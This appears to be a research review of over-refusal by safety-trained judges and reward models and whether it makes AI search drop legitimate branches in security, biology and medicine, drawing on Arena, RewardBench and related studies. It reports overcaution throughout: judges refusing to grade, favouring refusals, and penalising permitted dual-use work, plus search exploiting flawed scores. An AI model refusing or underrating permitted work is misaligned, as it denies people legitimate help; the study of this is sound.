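# Over-refusal by safety-trained judges and its effect on what AI search selects

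## How a judge decides which lines of reasoning survive

A language model often does better on a hard problem if it tries several approaches and keeps the promising ones. In many systems, a second language model, the judge, decides which to keep by scoring the candidates or comparing them. Developers usually build judges from models that have been through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Such models also refuse some legitimate requests, especially in computer security, biology and medicine. A judge with the same tendency could rate good work in those fields too low, and the system would then drop it for a reason unrelated to its quality. The damage would depend first on how the system uses the judge's score.

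### Three search methods

Test-time scaling means using extra computation when a model answers, without changing its parameters. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a search through partial reasoning, in which each state is the text written so far and each action adds a step. A branch is a partial line of reasoning that the system can continue or drop.

The simplest method is best-of-N. As *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes it, the model writes N complete answers independently, a judge scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Some versions save time by scoring answers while the model is still writing them and stopping the ones that score poorly.

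Beam search uses the judge's score at every step. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes a version in which the model writes N first steps, the judge picks the best N/M, and the model writes M continuations of each. The cycle repeats until the answers are finished or reach a maximum length. With N = 16 and M = 4, the judge scores sixteen branches in each round and drops twelve. The dropped branches are pruned, meaning that the search doesn't extend them again in that run, even if the next step would have solved the problem. A judge that is slightly biased against one kind of branch has a new opportunity to remove it in every round.

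Monte Carlo tree search, which first became known through computer Go, is more forgiving. It builds a tree of possible steps by repeating four phases. The program walks down the tree from the starting question, choosing a step at each fork (selection). The model writes one or more new steps at the point it reaches (expansion). The program then plays the line out to estimate how well it ends (simulation), and passes the result back up the path, updating the estimate for every step along it (backpropagation). Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, give the standard rule for the selection phase:

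$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}\,\right]$$

Here Q(s,a) is the estimated reward from taking step a at point s, N(s) counts the visits to that point, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried that step there, and c sets the weight of exploration. The judge's score enters through Q. The square-root term is large for steps that the search has rarely tried, so the search can return to a branch with a poor early score. This protects the branch against random error, which tends to average out over repeated scoring, but much less against score bias, a persistent error that does not shrink when the judge scores the same item again. The number of visits is also limited. Wei and colleagues (2026) list 16 to 128 simulated lines per problem as typical for mathematics.

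### What does the scoring

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. It may be told to give a mark out of ten, choose between two candidates or write a critique. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong commercial models agree well with human graders, though they have known biases, for instance towards answers of a certain length or in a certain position. One method in the survey, GenRM, prompts the model to say whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. In some systems, the model that writes the branches also grades them, so any reluctance in the writer is also present in the judge.

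A reward model is more specialised. Developers train it on preference data, usually people's choices between pairs of responses, to give each response a single quality score. It normally writes no text, so it cannot refuse in words, but it can still give a low score. A process reward model scores each reasoning step instead of only the finished answer, so it suits beam search. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), early work used these models mainly to re-rank complete answers, and later systems used them during the search to prune weak candidates as they appear. Step-by-step labels are expensive, and Wei and colleagues (2026) note that automated methods for producing them are still limited to narrow domains such as mathematics. A search over biology or security questions would therefore probably rely on a prompted judge or a general reward model.

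Systems can also combine signals. AlphaLLM, which Wei and colleagues describe, adds up a value estimate, a step score and an outcome score with fixed weights, so a bias in one of the three would affect the total only in proportion to its weight.

Verifiers are checks that involve no opinion, such as running a program against unit tests or passing a proof through a proof checker. The field uses the word loosely, and both Ji and colleagues and *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* also apply it to learned scorers. For questions about refusal, it is better to reserve the word for checks that need no judgement of tone or safety, because a learned scorer, unlike a unit test, can pick up a bias against certain subjects in training.

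### Refusal training and over-refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic form, used earlier at OpenAI, in which the model learns to comply fully if the request looks safe and to refuse outright if it does not.

Harmless requests can look like harmful ones. "How to kill a python process" is a question about stopping a running program, but a careless reader could take it to be about killing an animal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce over-refusal. The usual definition, given in *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), is that a model over-refuses when it withholds a helpful response even though a safe and plausible one exists.

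Lu and colleagues also show how the problem arises. They trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary questions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of toxic prompts, but rejection rates on harmless look-alikes also passed 20%. The explanation lies in how training spreads. Teaching a model to give response y to prompt x also changes the chance that it gives y to another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to how similar the model's internal computations make the two:

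$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

The researchers measured K during training and found that it stayed high between toxic prompts and their look-alikes, so training the model to refuse toxic prompts also made it more likely to refuse the look-alikes. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts rose to about 10% for part of the training. A shift of that size would rarely cause an actual refusal, but it might change a score, particularly if the score is itself a probability, as in GenRM. These were small models with a simple training recipe, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how often a leading model refuses today.

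A choice between answering in full and refusing works badly for dual-use subjects, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two questions seeking the same information about the electrical set-up for igniting a material common in fireworks. The model answered the neutrally worded question in full and refused the one that began by asking how to light the material at a distance. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded each response with the product of its helpfulness and safety scores, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. A model trained this way often gives general guidance without the operational detail. Leaving out detail that was safe to give is also over-refusal, but it is harder to spot than an outright refusal.

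The tendency to over-refuse varies widely between models, so a developer may pick a judge with a strong tendency or almost none. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, most of them from older generations, and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. Rates were more alike within a model family than between families, which suggests that each developer's training choices affect them. They also found practically no correlation (r = −0.03) between over-refusing and producing unsafe content. Cui and colleagues had tested 32 models and found that those which refused more toxic prompts also refused more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Both results can hold because a model may respond harmlessly to a toxic prompt without refusing it. Among recent models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1,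 two configurations of one model, reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics.

### How a search can lose a legitimate branch

Suppose a company asks an AI system whether a flaw in its own login page is real, and one branch of its search proposes a short program that exploits the flaw on a test copy. Security testers do this routinely. The search could lose the branch in three ways.

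The judge might give a sound line of reasoning on a sensitive topic 5 out of 10, where an equally sound one about slow page loading would get 8. Nothing in the system's records would look wrong, because a low score given out of caution looks the same as a low score given for poor work.

The judge might return no score. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, describes a case from ordinary benchmarking in which the judge, a Claude model, refused to grade two of the six safety items regardless of the candidate's answers. The benchmark kept averaging the other four, and the researchers later found the same gap in all eight of the project's earlier result files. In a search, the effect depends on how the program handles a missing score, which its programmer may not have considered carefully. If the program counts the score as zero or skips unscored branches,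 it drops the branch. If it asks the judge again, the branch may survive. Consistency statistics can also hide refusals. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether judges change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded, leaves refusals out of its agreement score because a judge that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

A safety gate might also remove the branch. A gate is a separate check, run before or after scoring, that admits or blocks content without ranking its quality. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that OpenAI's input moderation rejected every call that tried to use GPT-5.5 as a grader on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, so the study had to use an older model. Shorter prompts from another part of the study went through. When a gate blocks a call, the search program again receives no score, but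 the judge has not processed the material, so its training does not affect the outcome. Anthropic's system card makes a similar distinction. It says Fable 5.1 itself seldom over-refuses, but the company expects the separate classifiers around it to keep blocking some benign uses.

A gate can also trigger a fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model. The branch still gets a score, but from a weaker judge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Designers can also keep gates entirely separate from ranking, as Google did in Co-Scientist, a system that proposes and ranks research hypotheses.

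A verifier leaves little room for over-refusal. If the test program shows that the flaw exists, the branch passes, however alarming it reads. A gate could still block the branch, or the model that writes the branches could decline to propose it, but its score doesn't depend on a model's opinion. According to Wei and colleagues (2026), tree search also helps most where reliable checks exist, with typical gains of 10–40% over taking the model's single most likely answer. On open-ended tasks without such checks, the gains are usually marginal. The concern about over-refusing judges therefore applies to searches that depend on a model's opinion, where scores are already least reliable.

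### Four links from refusal to selection

For trained caution to steer what a search returns, four things have to be true:

1. Safety-trained models over-refuse in security, biology and medicine.
2. The tendency carries over from answering requests to scoring other models' work.
3. Search enlarges the resulting bias.
4. The cause is the judge's trained values, and not something else that lowers the same scores.

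General benchmarks provide only partial evidence of over-refusal in these fields. Many of the false alarms that Al Hasan and Biswas found were about persuasion, political disagreement and other socially sensitive subjects, which are very different from laboratory protocols or penetration tests.

The least obvious step is that over-refusal carries over to scoring, because refusal training pairs requests with refusals, and grading someone else's answer is a different sort of request. Cui and colleagues rejected Claude 3 Opus as overly conservative when choosing models to label prompts as safe or toxic, which hints that overcaution can affect judging. But they also cite research suggesting that a model's skill as a judge is distinct from its safety alignment. Labelling prompts for toxicity is itself a safety task, so an overcautious labeller could still judge quality fairly.

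The general idea that search makes scoring errors worse has better support. Wei and colleagues (2026) report that when a reward model tracks correctness only weakly, search exploits the flaws in the score, and extra computation can lower accuracy. That finding covers scoring errors of all kinds, not caution in particular. Measuring the effect properly would require testing the judge on what a search produces, which *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents for the physical world, lists as an open problem.

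A low score for the login-page branch could mean that the program was badly written, that the judge was following grading instructions to penalise risk, or that it had too little knowledge of security. The cleanest test of safety training's effect would compare the same model before and after that training, on the same branches with the same instructions. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for alignment training in general. Training made the models favour certain scores regardless of the input, although the trained models were still better evaluators overall. The study did not cover refusal or sensitive subjects.

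No study found so far measures all four links together. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) comes close, but it studies reasoning within one model, with no judge choosing between branches. It found that safety-trained reasoning models cannot explore potentially harmful lines of thought in a controlled way, and it reduced over-refusal by rewarding a small model for exploring them and then returning to a safe answer.

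## Model judges and human users rating the same refusals

Having model judges and people rate the same refusals can show whether over-refusal carries over into judging. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch gave the same pairs of answers to two model judges and compared their verdicts with the votes.

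### The Arena comparison

The dataset contained 57,477 pairs of answers. Pasch kept the 49,938 from conversations with a single prompt, so that later turns could not affect the vote. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B. Pasch told them to pick the better answer or call a tie, as the users had done.

Pasch used a classifier to find the refusals among almost 100,000 responses. The classifier, a small language model trained on 3,500 hand-labelled examples, sorts responses into five types. In an ethical refusal, the responding model declines on grounds such as safety or legality. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the data or the ability, for instance when someone asks for the current price of gold. In an ethical or technical disclaimer, it raises the same kind of concern but still answers. For example, it might discourage gambling and then give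 the betting formula, or say that it can't know a football team's line-up and then guess it. All other responses are classed as ordinary answers.

The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of held-out examples. Its errors probably make the differences between response types look smaller, but they can't easily create a gap between users' and judges' ratings, because both groups rated the same responses under the same labels.

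The table gives the percentage of wins, losses and ties for each type.

| Type of response | Share of responses | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.1% | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30 / 39 / 31 | 43 / 48 / 9 | 44 / 53 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
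| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users judged them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama did. Part of this difference arises because the models declared ties much less often than users did, which raised the win rates of most types of response. Without ties, the gap remains large for ethical refusals, which won 14% of decided comparisons judged by users, 38% by GPT-4o and 32% by Llama. It almost disappears for technical refusals, which won 26%, 31% and 27% respectively.

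Pasch also ran a regression to estimate how much each type of response lowers the chance of winning, compared with an ordinary answer. It adjusts for the response's length and similarity to the prompt, and for the same features of the opposing response. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

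Users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalized technical refusals more. Llama looks less biased than GPT-4o if we consider only ethical refusals, but it penalized technical refusals more than users did. Relative to technical refusals, ethical refusals did about 20 points better with GPT-4o than with users and about 18 points better with Llama than with users, so the two judges are nearly alike on this measure.

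### Safety training or style

Pasch calls this gap "moderation bias", a systematic tendency of model judges to reward refusals more than human users do. Pasch attributes it to safety training, in which developers train models to treat declining a risky request as good behaviour, and the models then reward the same behaviour when judging other models' answers. Earlier research had found that judges favour certain styles, such as long, confident or emotionally neutral answers, but a preference for the impersonal style of refusals should also have helped technical refusals, and it didn't.

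This is a reasonable inference, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different kinds of prompt. A question about the gold price and a question about how to break into a computer will get very different ordinary answers. With the second prompt, the refusal may win because the judge marks down the other answer for its content. The verdicts alone don't show whether the judge is favoring the refusal or penalizing the other answer. The difference matters for a search because a judge that penalizes sensitive content would do so even when none of the candidates is a refusal.

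Style may also matter more on sensitive topics than elsewhere. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of responses to prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, but left the full answers in place. They asked eleven judges which version was safer, the original or the apologetic one. The two should have tied, but the apologetic version's wins exceeded its losses by 83 percentage points with GPT-4o as judge and by 66 points with Llama 3 70B. In more realistic comparisons between different models' responses, adding the apology shifted win rates by 13 points with GPT-4o and 6 with Llama.

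These judges rated safety, while Pasch's rated overall quality, so the numbers don't carry over directly. Still, both of Pasch's judges evidently score a response higher when it contains a stock phrase. They may have learned to do this in safety training. Pasch would then be right about the source, but the judges would be responding to familiar wording rather than assessing harm. Pasch did not compare models before and after safety training and makes no causal claim.

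### Whether the users were right

The gap is an error by the judges only if the users were right, and Pasch deliberately takes no position on whether they were. Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to correctness. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with fluent but false answers than with refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that users tend to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests, and that many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get around its safeguards. Arena voters may be particularly unconcerned about harm. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compares several collections of human preferences, reports that Arena votes show roughly no preference for less harmful answers or for ethical considerations, unlike the judgements in some other collections.

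Users' dislike of refusals also varies. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared conversations that opened with nearly identical prompts, where the same model refused one user and answered another. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again. The other six showed no clear effect. Pasch might have found a smaller gap with a different group of users.

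Some of the refused prompts probably deserved refusal. In an earlier paper on the same votes, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 30% of the prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal. The other 70% often involved topics such as light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. Users preferred the refusal 11% of the time when the prompt was flagged and 7% of the time when it was not.

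Pasch did not divide the judges' verdicts between flagged and unflagged prompts, but some of their leniency towards refusals probably extends to prompts that the filter did not flag. If GPT-4o had treated refusals of unflagged prompts exactly as users did, it would have had to prefer the refusal for nearly nine in ten of the flagged prompts to reach its overall rate of 31%. However, a filter can miss harmful requests, so refusing some of the unflagged prompts may also have been sensible.

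### A refusal against a substantive branch

In the earlier search over the login-page flaw, one branch could write the test program while another refuses on ethical grounds. How often would the judge wrongly keep the refusal?

The overall win rates don't answer this, because some refusals in the Arena faced other refusals. Users could call such a pair a tie, but a judge that seldom declares ties will often give one of the two refusals a win. The useful figure is how often a refusal beats an ordinary answer. For users, Pasch reports 4%. There is no published equivalent for the judges, but we can make a rough estimate by taking the ordinary answer's win rate and subtracting the regression penalty for an ethical refusal:

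- Users: 36 − 32 = 4%
- GPT-4o: 46 − 12 = 34%
- Llama 3 70B: 50 − 23 = 27%

The estimate for users matches the observed figure, which is somewhat reassuring. The estimates for the two judges are probably a little high, since refusals tend to be short and both judges favoured longer responses. Even so, they suggest that a refusal would beat a substantive answer in roughly a quarter to a third of comparisons, though the substantive branch would still win more often than it lost.

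Having more candidates lowers the risk of selecting a refusal, up to a point. In a knockout among eight branches, one of them a refusal, the refusal has to win three rounds in a row. At 34% a round, that happens about 4% of the time if the rounds are independent, but they probably aren't. If the judge favors refusals on the topic, a refusal that has beaten one sound answer will likely beat the next, and the risk rises back towards 34%.

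Asking the same judge again would do little to correct this. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their safety comparisons, GPT-4o changed only 3.1% of its verdicts and Llama 3 70B changed 4.2%. A panel of three models, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was generally less sensitive to apologies than single judges, but apologies still affected its verdicts.

Most branches in a search will not be refusals, however. The choice will more often be between a full answer and a cautious one, and here the Arena data give much less cause for concern. The nearest equivalent to a cautious answer in the data is one with an ethical disclaimer. Such answers did 6 points worse with users, 5 points worse with GPT-4o and 11 points worse with Llama, so GPT-4o penalized disclaimers about as much as users did, and Llama penalized them more. A branch that wrote the test program and added a warning would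 have no obvious advantage over one that just wrote the program.

That leaves out answers that omit safe details without saying so, which Pasch's classifier would probably count as ordinary answers. The Arena comparison also covers only prompted judges, not reward models.

### Newer judges and a conflicting result

Both judges date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the Arena comparison with judges from 2025 or 2026. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) comes closest to a replication. It compared human preferences with the verdicts of three language models, using more than 27,000 pairs of responses from several datasets. It looked for the features that drive a judge's choices without starting from a list of suspected biases, and it also found that the models preferred refusals of sensitive requests more often than people did. This makes it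 less likely that Pasch's result is specific to one dataset.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined pairs of responses from the MultiPref dataset in which one response complied, the other refused, and human annotators disagreed about which was better. The model judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In another 21 disputed cases from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, the judge preferred compliance every time. Zhang and colleagues worry that judges penalize models for refusing, the opposite of Pasch's concern.

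The findings conflict less than they appear to, because Pasch's judges also picked refusals less often than the competing responses. But when people are divided, a judge with a strong moderation bias should choose the refusal more than 18% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the two studies compared judges with different groups of people. Arena voters care little about harmlessness and MultiPref's annotators care more, so the same judge could seem to favor refusals too much compared with the first group and too little compared with the second. If so, moderation bias measures the difference between a judge and a particular group of people, and its size in one setting is a poor guide to its size in another. For a search in security or biology, the relevant group would be specialists in the field, and none of these studies collected their ratings.

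Newer judges can at least recognise a refusal. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1 and human annotators labelled the same responses from three versions of a model for unwarranted refusal. GPT-5.1's labels gave rates of 19.5%, 14.5% and 9.0%, and the annotators' labels gave 21.5%, 15.0% and 10.0%. If judges of this generation overrate refusals, they probably don't do so by mistaking them for answers.

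Studies in which model judges rated harm found errors in both directions. Of 500 responses in *SARSteer* (2025), the judge labelled 43 unsafe that people considered safe, and three safe that people considered unsafe. Its labels apparently depended on the topic rather than on what the response said about it. But in *PowerBench* (2026), the judge, a recent DeepSeek model, marked none of 60 responses harmful, while most annotators thought that six were. Model judges are evidently not all overcautious, so a developer would have to test the one in use.

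Zhang and colleagues found that when both responses refused, the judge preferred those that suggested a solution or encouraged the user to seek professional help, and marked down those that only said they could not comply. GPT-5 is trained to offer safe guidance instead of a bare refusal. Refusals from models trained this way may therefore score higher with a judge than the short refusals common in the Arena data, even if the judge has become less lenient towards refusals in general.

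## Reward models scoring answers, partial answers and refusals

The Arena comparison covered only prompted judges, but many searches use a reward model instead. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reward models, and GPT-4o as a prompted judge, on responses ranging from a flat refusal to full help.

### Five responses to the same question

GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question. A direct refusal declines in a sentence, and an explained refusal adds the reason. A redirection declines but offers safer information on a related topic. Partial compliance sounds cooperative but gives only general information, with no indication that details the user could act on have been left out. Full compliance answers the question.

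The questions came from two sets. One contains 45 neutral questions, such as which documents prove someone's identity, each paired with a benign motive (a notary preparing for a signing) and a malicious one (someone planning to impersonate another person). The other contains 440 queries from CASE-Bench, a benchmark of requests that look harmful until the context explains them. The researchers scored the responses with no stated motive, with a benign one and with a malicious one. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers converted each model's scores to distances from that model's average.

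A malicious motive changed most of the models' scores sharply. On the neutral questions it reversed the order, so that direct and explained refusals scored highest instead of full and partial compliance. This is reasonable, since helping an impersonator is worse than helping a notary, but it means a branch's score depends on the information the reward model receives about the purpose of the work. In the search over the login-page flaw, the user's question makes clear that the company owns the page. If the search program passes the reward model only a branch and a short sub-question that omit this fact, the same exploit program might score much lower.

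On the harmful-looking queries, QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the other models ranked it lower. One of the others has the same training method as QRM-Gemma and another has the same base model, so sharing either one doesn't guarantee similar rankings. A developer who swaps reward models could turn an overcautious search into an overly permissive one without noticing.

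Partial compliance often scored lowest of the four strategies that hold something back, on both sets of questions and with every motive. This seems to conflict with its high ranking on neutral questions with benign motives, unless the models also disagreed there. In the same study, 480 people rated 3,840 responses on seven-point scales, and they rated partial compliance highest of the four. Compared with full compliance, it lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points, explained refusals and redirections by about 2.7, and direct refusals by 3.45.

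Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance. That conclusion may be premature, because the partial responses were deliberately vague, and a vague answer to a harmless question is a poor answer. Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although only the refusal makes clear that something is being withheld. They also reacted well to full compliance when assigned a malicious motive. These preferences are useful for designing a chatbot, but they don't establish which response deserves the higher score.

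### Unfinished branches

The low scores matter more in a search, where most branches are partial until the last round. Unlike partial compliance, an unfinished branch will supply the detail later, but a reward model scores only the text written so far. Suppose the first step in the login-page search is "Flaws like this usually lie in how the page handles session cookies, so start there." This fits the definition of partial compliance almost exactly, because it is on topic but general, contains no refusal, and doesn't yet give the user something to act on.

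A refusal is complete after one sentence, so in the first round of a beam search the reward model may compare a finished refusal with several unfinished answers. If it ranks refusals above partial compliance, as many of the models in the study did, the search keeps the refusal and drops some of the unfinished answers before reaching the later steps that would have raised their scores.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and Zheng and colleagues scored only complete responses. The risk depends on the search method. Best-of-N usually avoids the problem because it scores finished answers, and Monte Carlo tree search reduces it by completing partial answers before scoring them. Beam search with a general reward model is most at risk. A process reward model should handle unfinished answers better, if one exists for the subject.

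### Choosing between an answer and a refusal

Benchmarks that pair a helpful answer with a refusal give more reassuring results. The best known is RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A scorer is right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

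RewardBench's safety section has 740 items. In 250 of them, the prompt contains an alarming word but is harmless, so the model should prefer an answer to a refusal. These prompts come from XSTest, an earlier test set for exaggerated caution. The correct choice is a refusal for another 154 XSTest prompts and for the remaining 336 items, which come from other sources. Because about two-thirds of the section rewards refusing, a reward model that refuses too readily can still get a high overall safety score. Comparing its scores on the two groups of XSTest prompts helps reveal this problem.

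The table gives the percentage of correct choices on each. The first five rows are from Lambert and colleagues. The last two are from *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), a paper on having a judge write its own grading criteria. They show results for prompted judges with a basic prompt, without the paper's method.

| Scorer | Harmless prompt, answer preferred | Harmful prompt, refusal preferred |
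|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 87.2% | 100.0% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 56.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 41.6% | 80.5% |
| UltraRM-13B | 94.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.0% | 83.8% |

Some scorers of that period over-rewarded refusals. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored the refusal higher on 58% of the harmless prompts, which is worse than guessing. UltraRM-13B had the opposite fault and often scored a harmful answer higher than a refusal.

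The way the Qwen and StableLM models produce scores helps explain how a habit of refusing can carry over into judging. Both are chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a model's probabilities using pairs of better and worse responses. Such a model can serve as a reward model through the formula

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

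Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability for the reference model, usually the model before this training, and β is a constant. The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A refusal's score therefore measures how much preference training raised the probability of refusing. If the training made the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the model will score those refusals higher. Refusals the model learned before this training cancel out, because they are just as likely under the reference model.

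This link is built into DPO scorers, but its direction depends on the training data. Tulu-2-DPO-70B, another such model, did well on both kinds of prompt. Lambert and colleagues also compare two versions of Zephyr, a small model, that differ only in how its developers filtered the preference data. The version trained with refusals left in scored 74.3% on the safety section, and the version trained without them scored 61.0%. Refusals in the training data appear to affect how a model scores responses as well as how it writes them, but the overall safety score doesn't show whether the model came to favor refusals too much. The formula doesn't apply to reward models trained separately as classifiers, such as ArmoRM and Starling, because they don't score a response by their own probability of writing it.

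### How well the prompted judges did

GPT-4o's 95.2% means it wrongly chose the refusal on about 12 of the 250 harmless prompts. This is much better than the result estimated from the Arena data, where it would prefer a refusal to an ordinary answer about a third of the time.

The prompts are probably the main reason. An XSTest prompt such as "How to kill a python process" is harmless as soon as the reader understands it. The Arena prompts that drew refusals were more mixed, and some probably should have been refused. XSTest has also been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train their models on similar examples. A high XSTest score shows that a judge can recognise harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of how the judge handles dual-use work, where the concern has some basis. For example, a program that exploits a login page could be used in an attack,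 and the judge has to recognise that the task is legitimate anyway.

When these judges made mistakes on safety items, they often preferred an answer to a refusal. Llama 3.1 70B preferred the harmful answer on 16% of the XSTest prompts that called for refusal. RewardBench also includes 136 questions from the Do-Not-Answer collection that models should decline. GPT-4o chose the refusal on only 58.1% of these and Llama on 55.1%. A judge generally biased towards refusals should have done well on them.

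The grading instructions also affect a judge's accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues used a standard judging prompt instead of their basic one, Llama's accuracy on the harmful XSTest prompts rose from 83.8% to 96.3%, while its accuracy on the harmless ones fell from 98.0% to 94.0%. The standard prompt evidently made it more inclined to choose refusals. Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, scored 90.8% on the harmless prompts with the standard prompt, but 86.8% when instructed to write its own criteria first and include harmlessness among them. With the same change, GPT-4o improved from 95.6% to 98.0%. Mentioning harm in the instructions won't necessarily make every judge more cautious, so developers would need to test their own prompt with their own judge.

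### Controlling for style

A refusal is usually shorter and plainer than a full answer, so a reward model could pass the RewardBench test just by favouring long responses. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes this harder. It pairs GPT-4o's answers to harmless but alarming prompts from XSTest with refusals that the same model wrote when told to be overcautious, and counts the refusal as the wrong choice. After filtering, 157 of these prompts remained. A matching set of 284 harmful prompts pairs a GPT-4o refusal with a harmful answer from a model without safety restrictions.

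Each response has three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. A scorer compares each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. In the three hardest, the wrong response is longer or better formatted. On a harmless prompt, the scorer could be comparing a brief answer with a long, well-formatted refusal.

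Such comparisons are closer to a search in which a terse but correct branch competes with a well-written explanation of why the system can't help. When style favoured the wrong response, even leading reward models averaged only 46.6% accuracy across all the benchmark's subjects, which also include chat, code and mathematics. Liu and colleagues thus show that style can outweigh substance in general, but the average doesn't measure how often a polished refusal beats a short answer.

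### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, cannot detect over-refusal. The reward model chooses the best of four responses, so guessing is right a quarter of the time. Each of the 450 safety items contains one refusal and three responses that comply, and the refusal is always correct. A reward model that always chose the refusal would score 100% on these items.

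Leading models do well on the benchmark's safety items. Skywork-Reward-V2, a small reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 96.7%. Among prompted judges, Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.1%. The models therefore usually prefer a refusal when the benchmark considers one appropriate, but its standards are rather cautious in places. In one published example, the correct response refuses to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the safety items as possibly mislabelled. One of them asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The response marked correct declines on copyright grounds, and the rejected one outlines some fan fiction.

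The newest results show that a judge's preference for refusals can change quickly. *VERA* (2026) adapted judges built on Qwen3 models using other judges' verdicts and Arena votes, without any training aimed at safety. Accuracy on the safety items fell from 81.4% to 50.4% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The Arena votes may have contributed, since those voters disliked refusals and cared little about harm. The adapted judges might have become worse at recognising harm, or lost an excessive preference for refusals along with the justified one. The test included no harmless prompts, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

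Developers have some reason to trust RewardBench 2 as a guide to how well a reward model selects answers. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, and the models' average performance there correlated strongly with their average RewardBench 2 scores (r = 0.87). But those benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, factual questions and instruction following, not sensitive subjects, where a bias against legitimate work would matter most.

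### Comparing two substantive answers

None of these benchmarks tests whether a judge ranks two substantive answers fairly when one deals with more sensitive material. Preferring an answer to a flat refusal is easy, so a judge could pass them all and still drop good work in a search.

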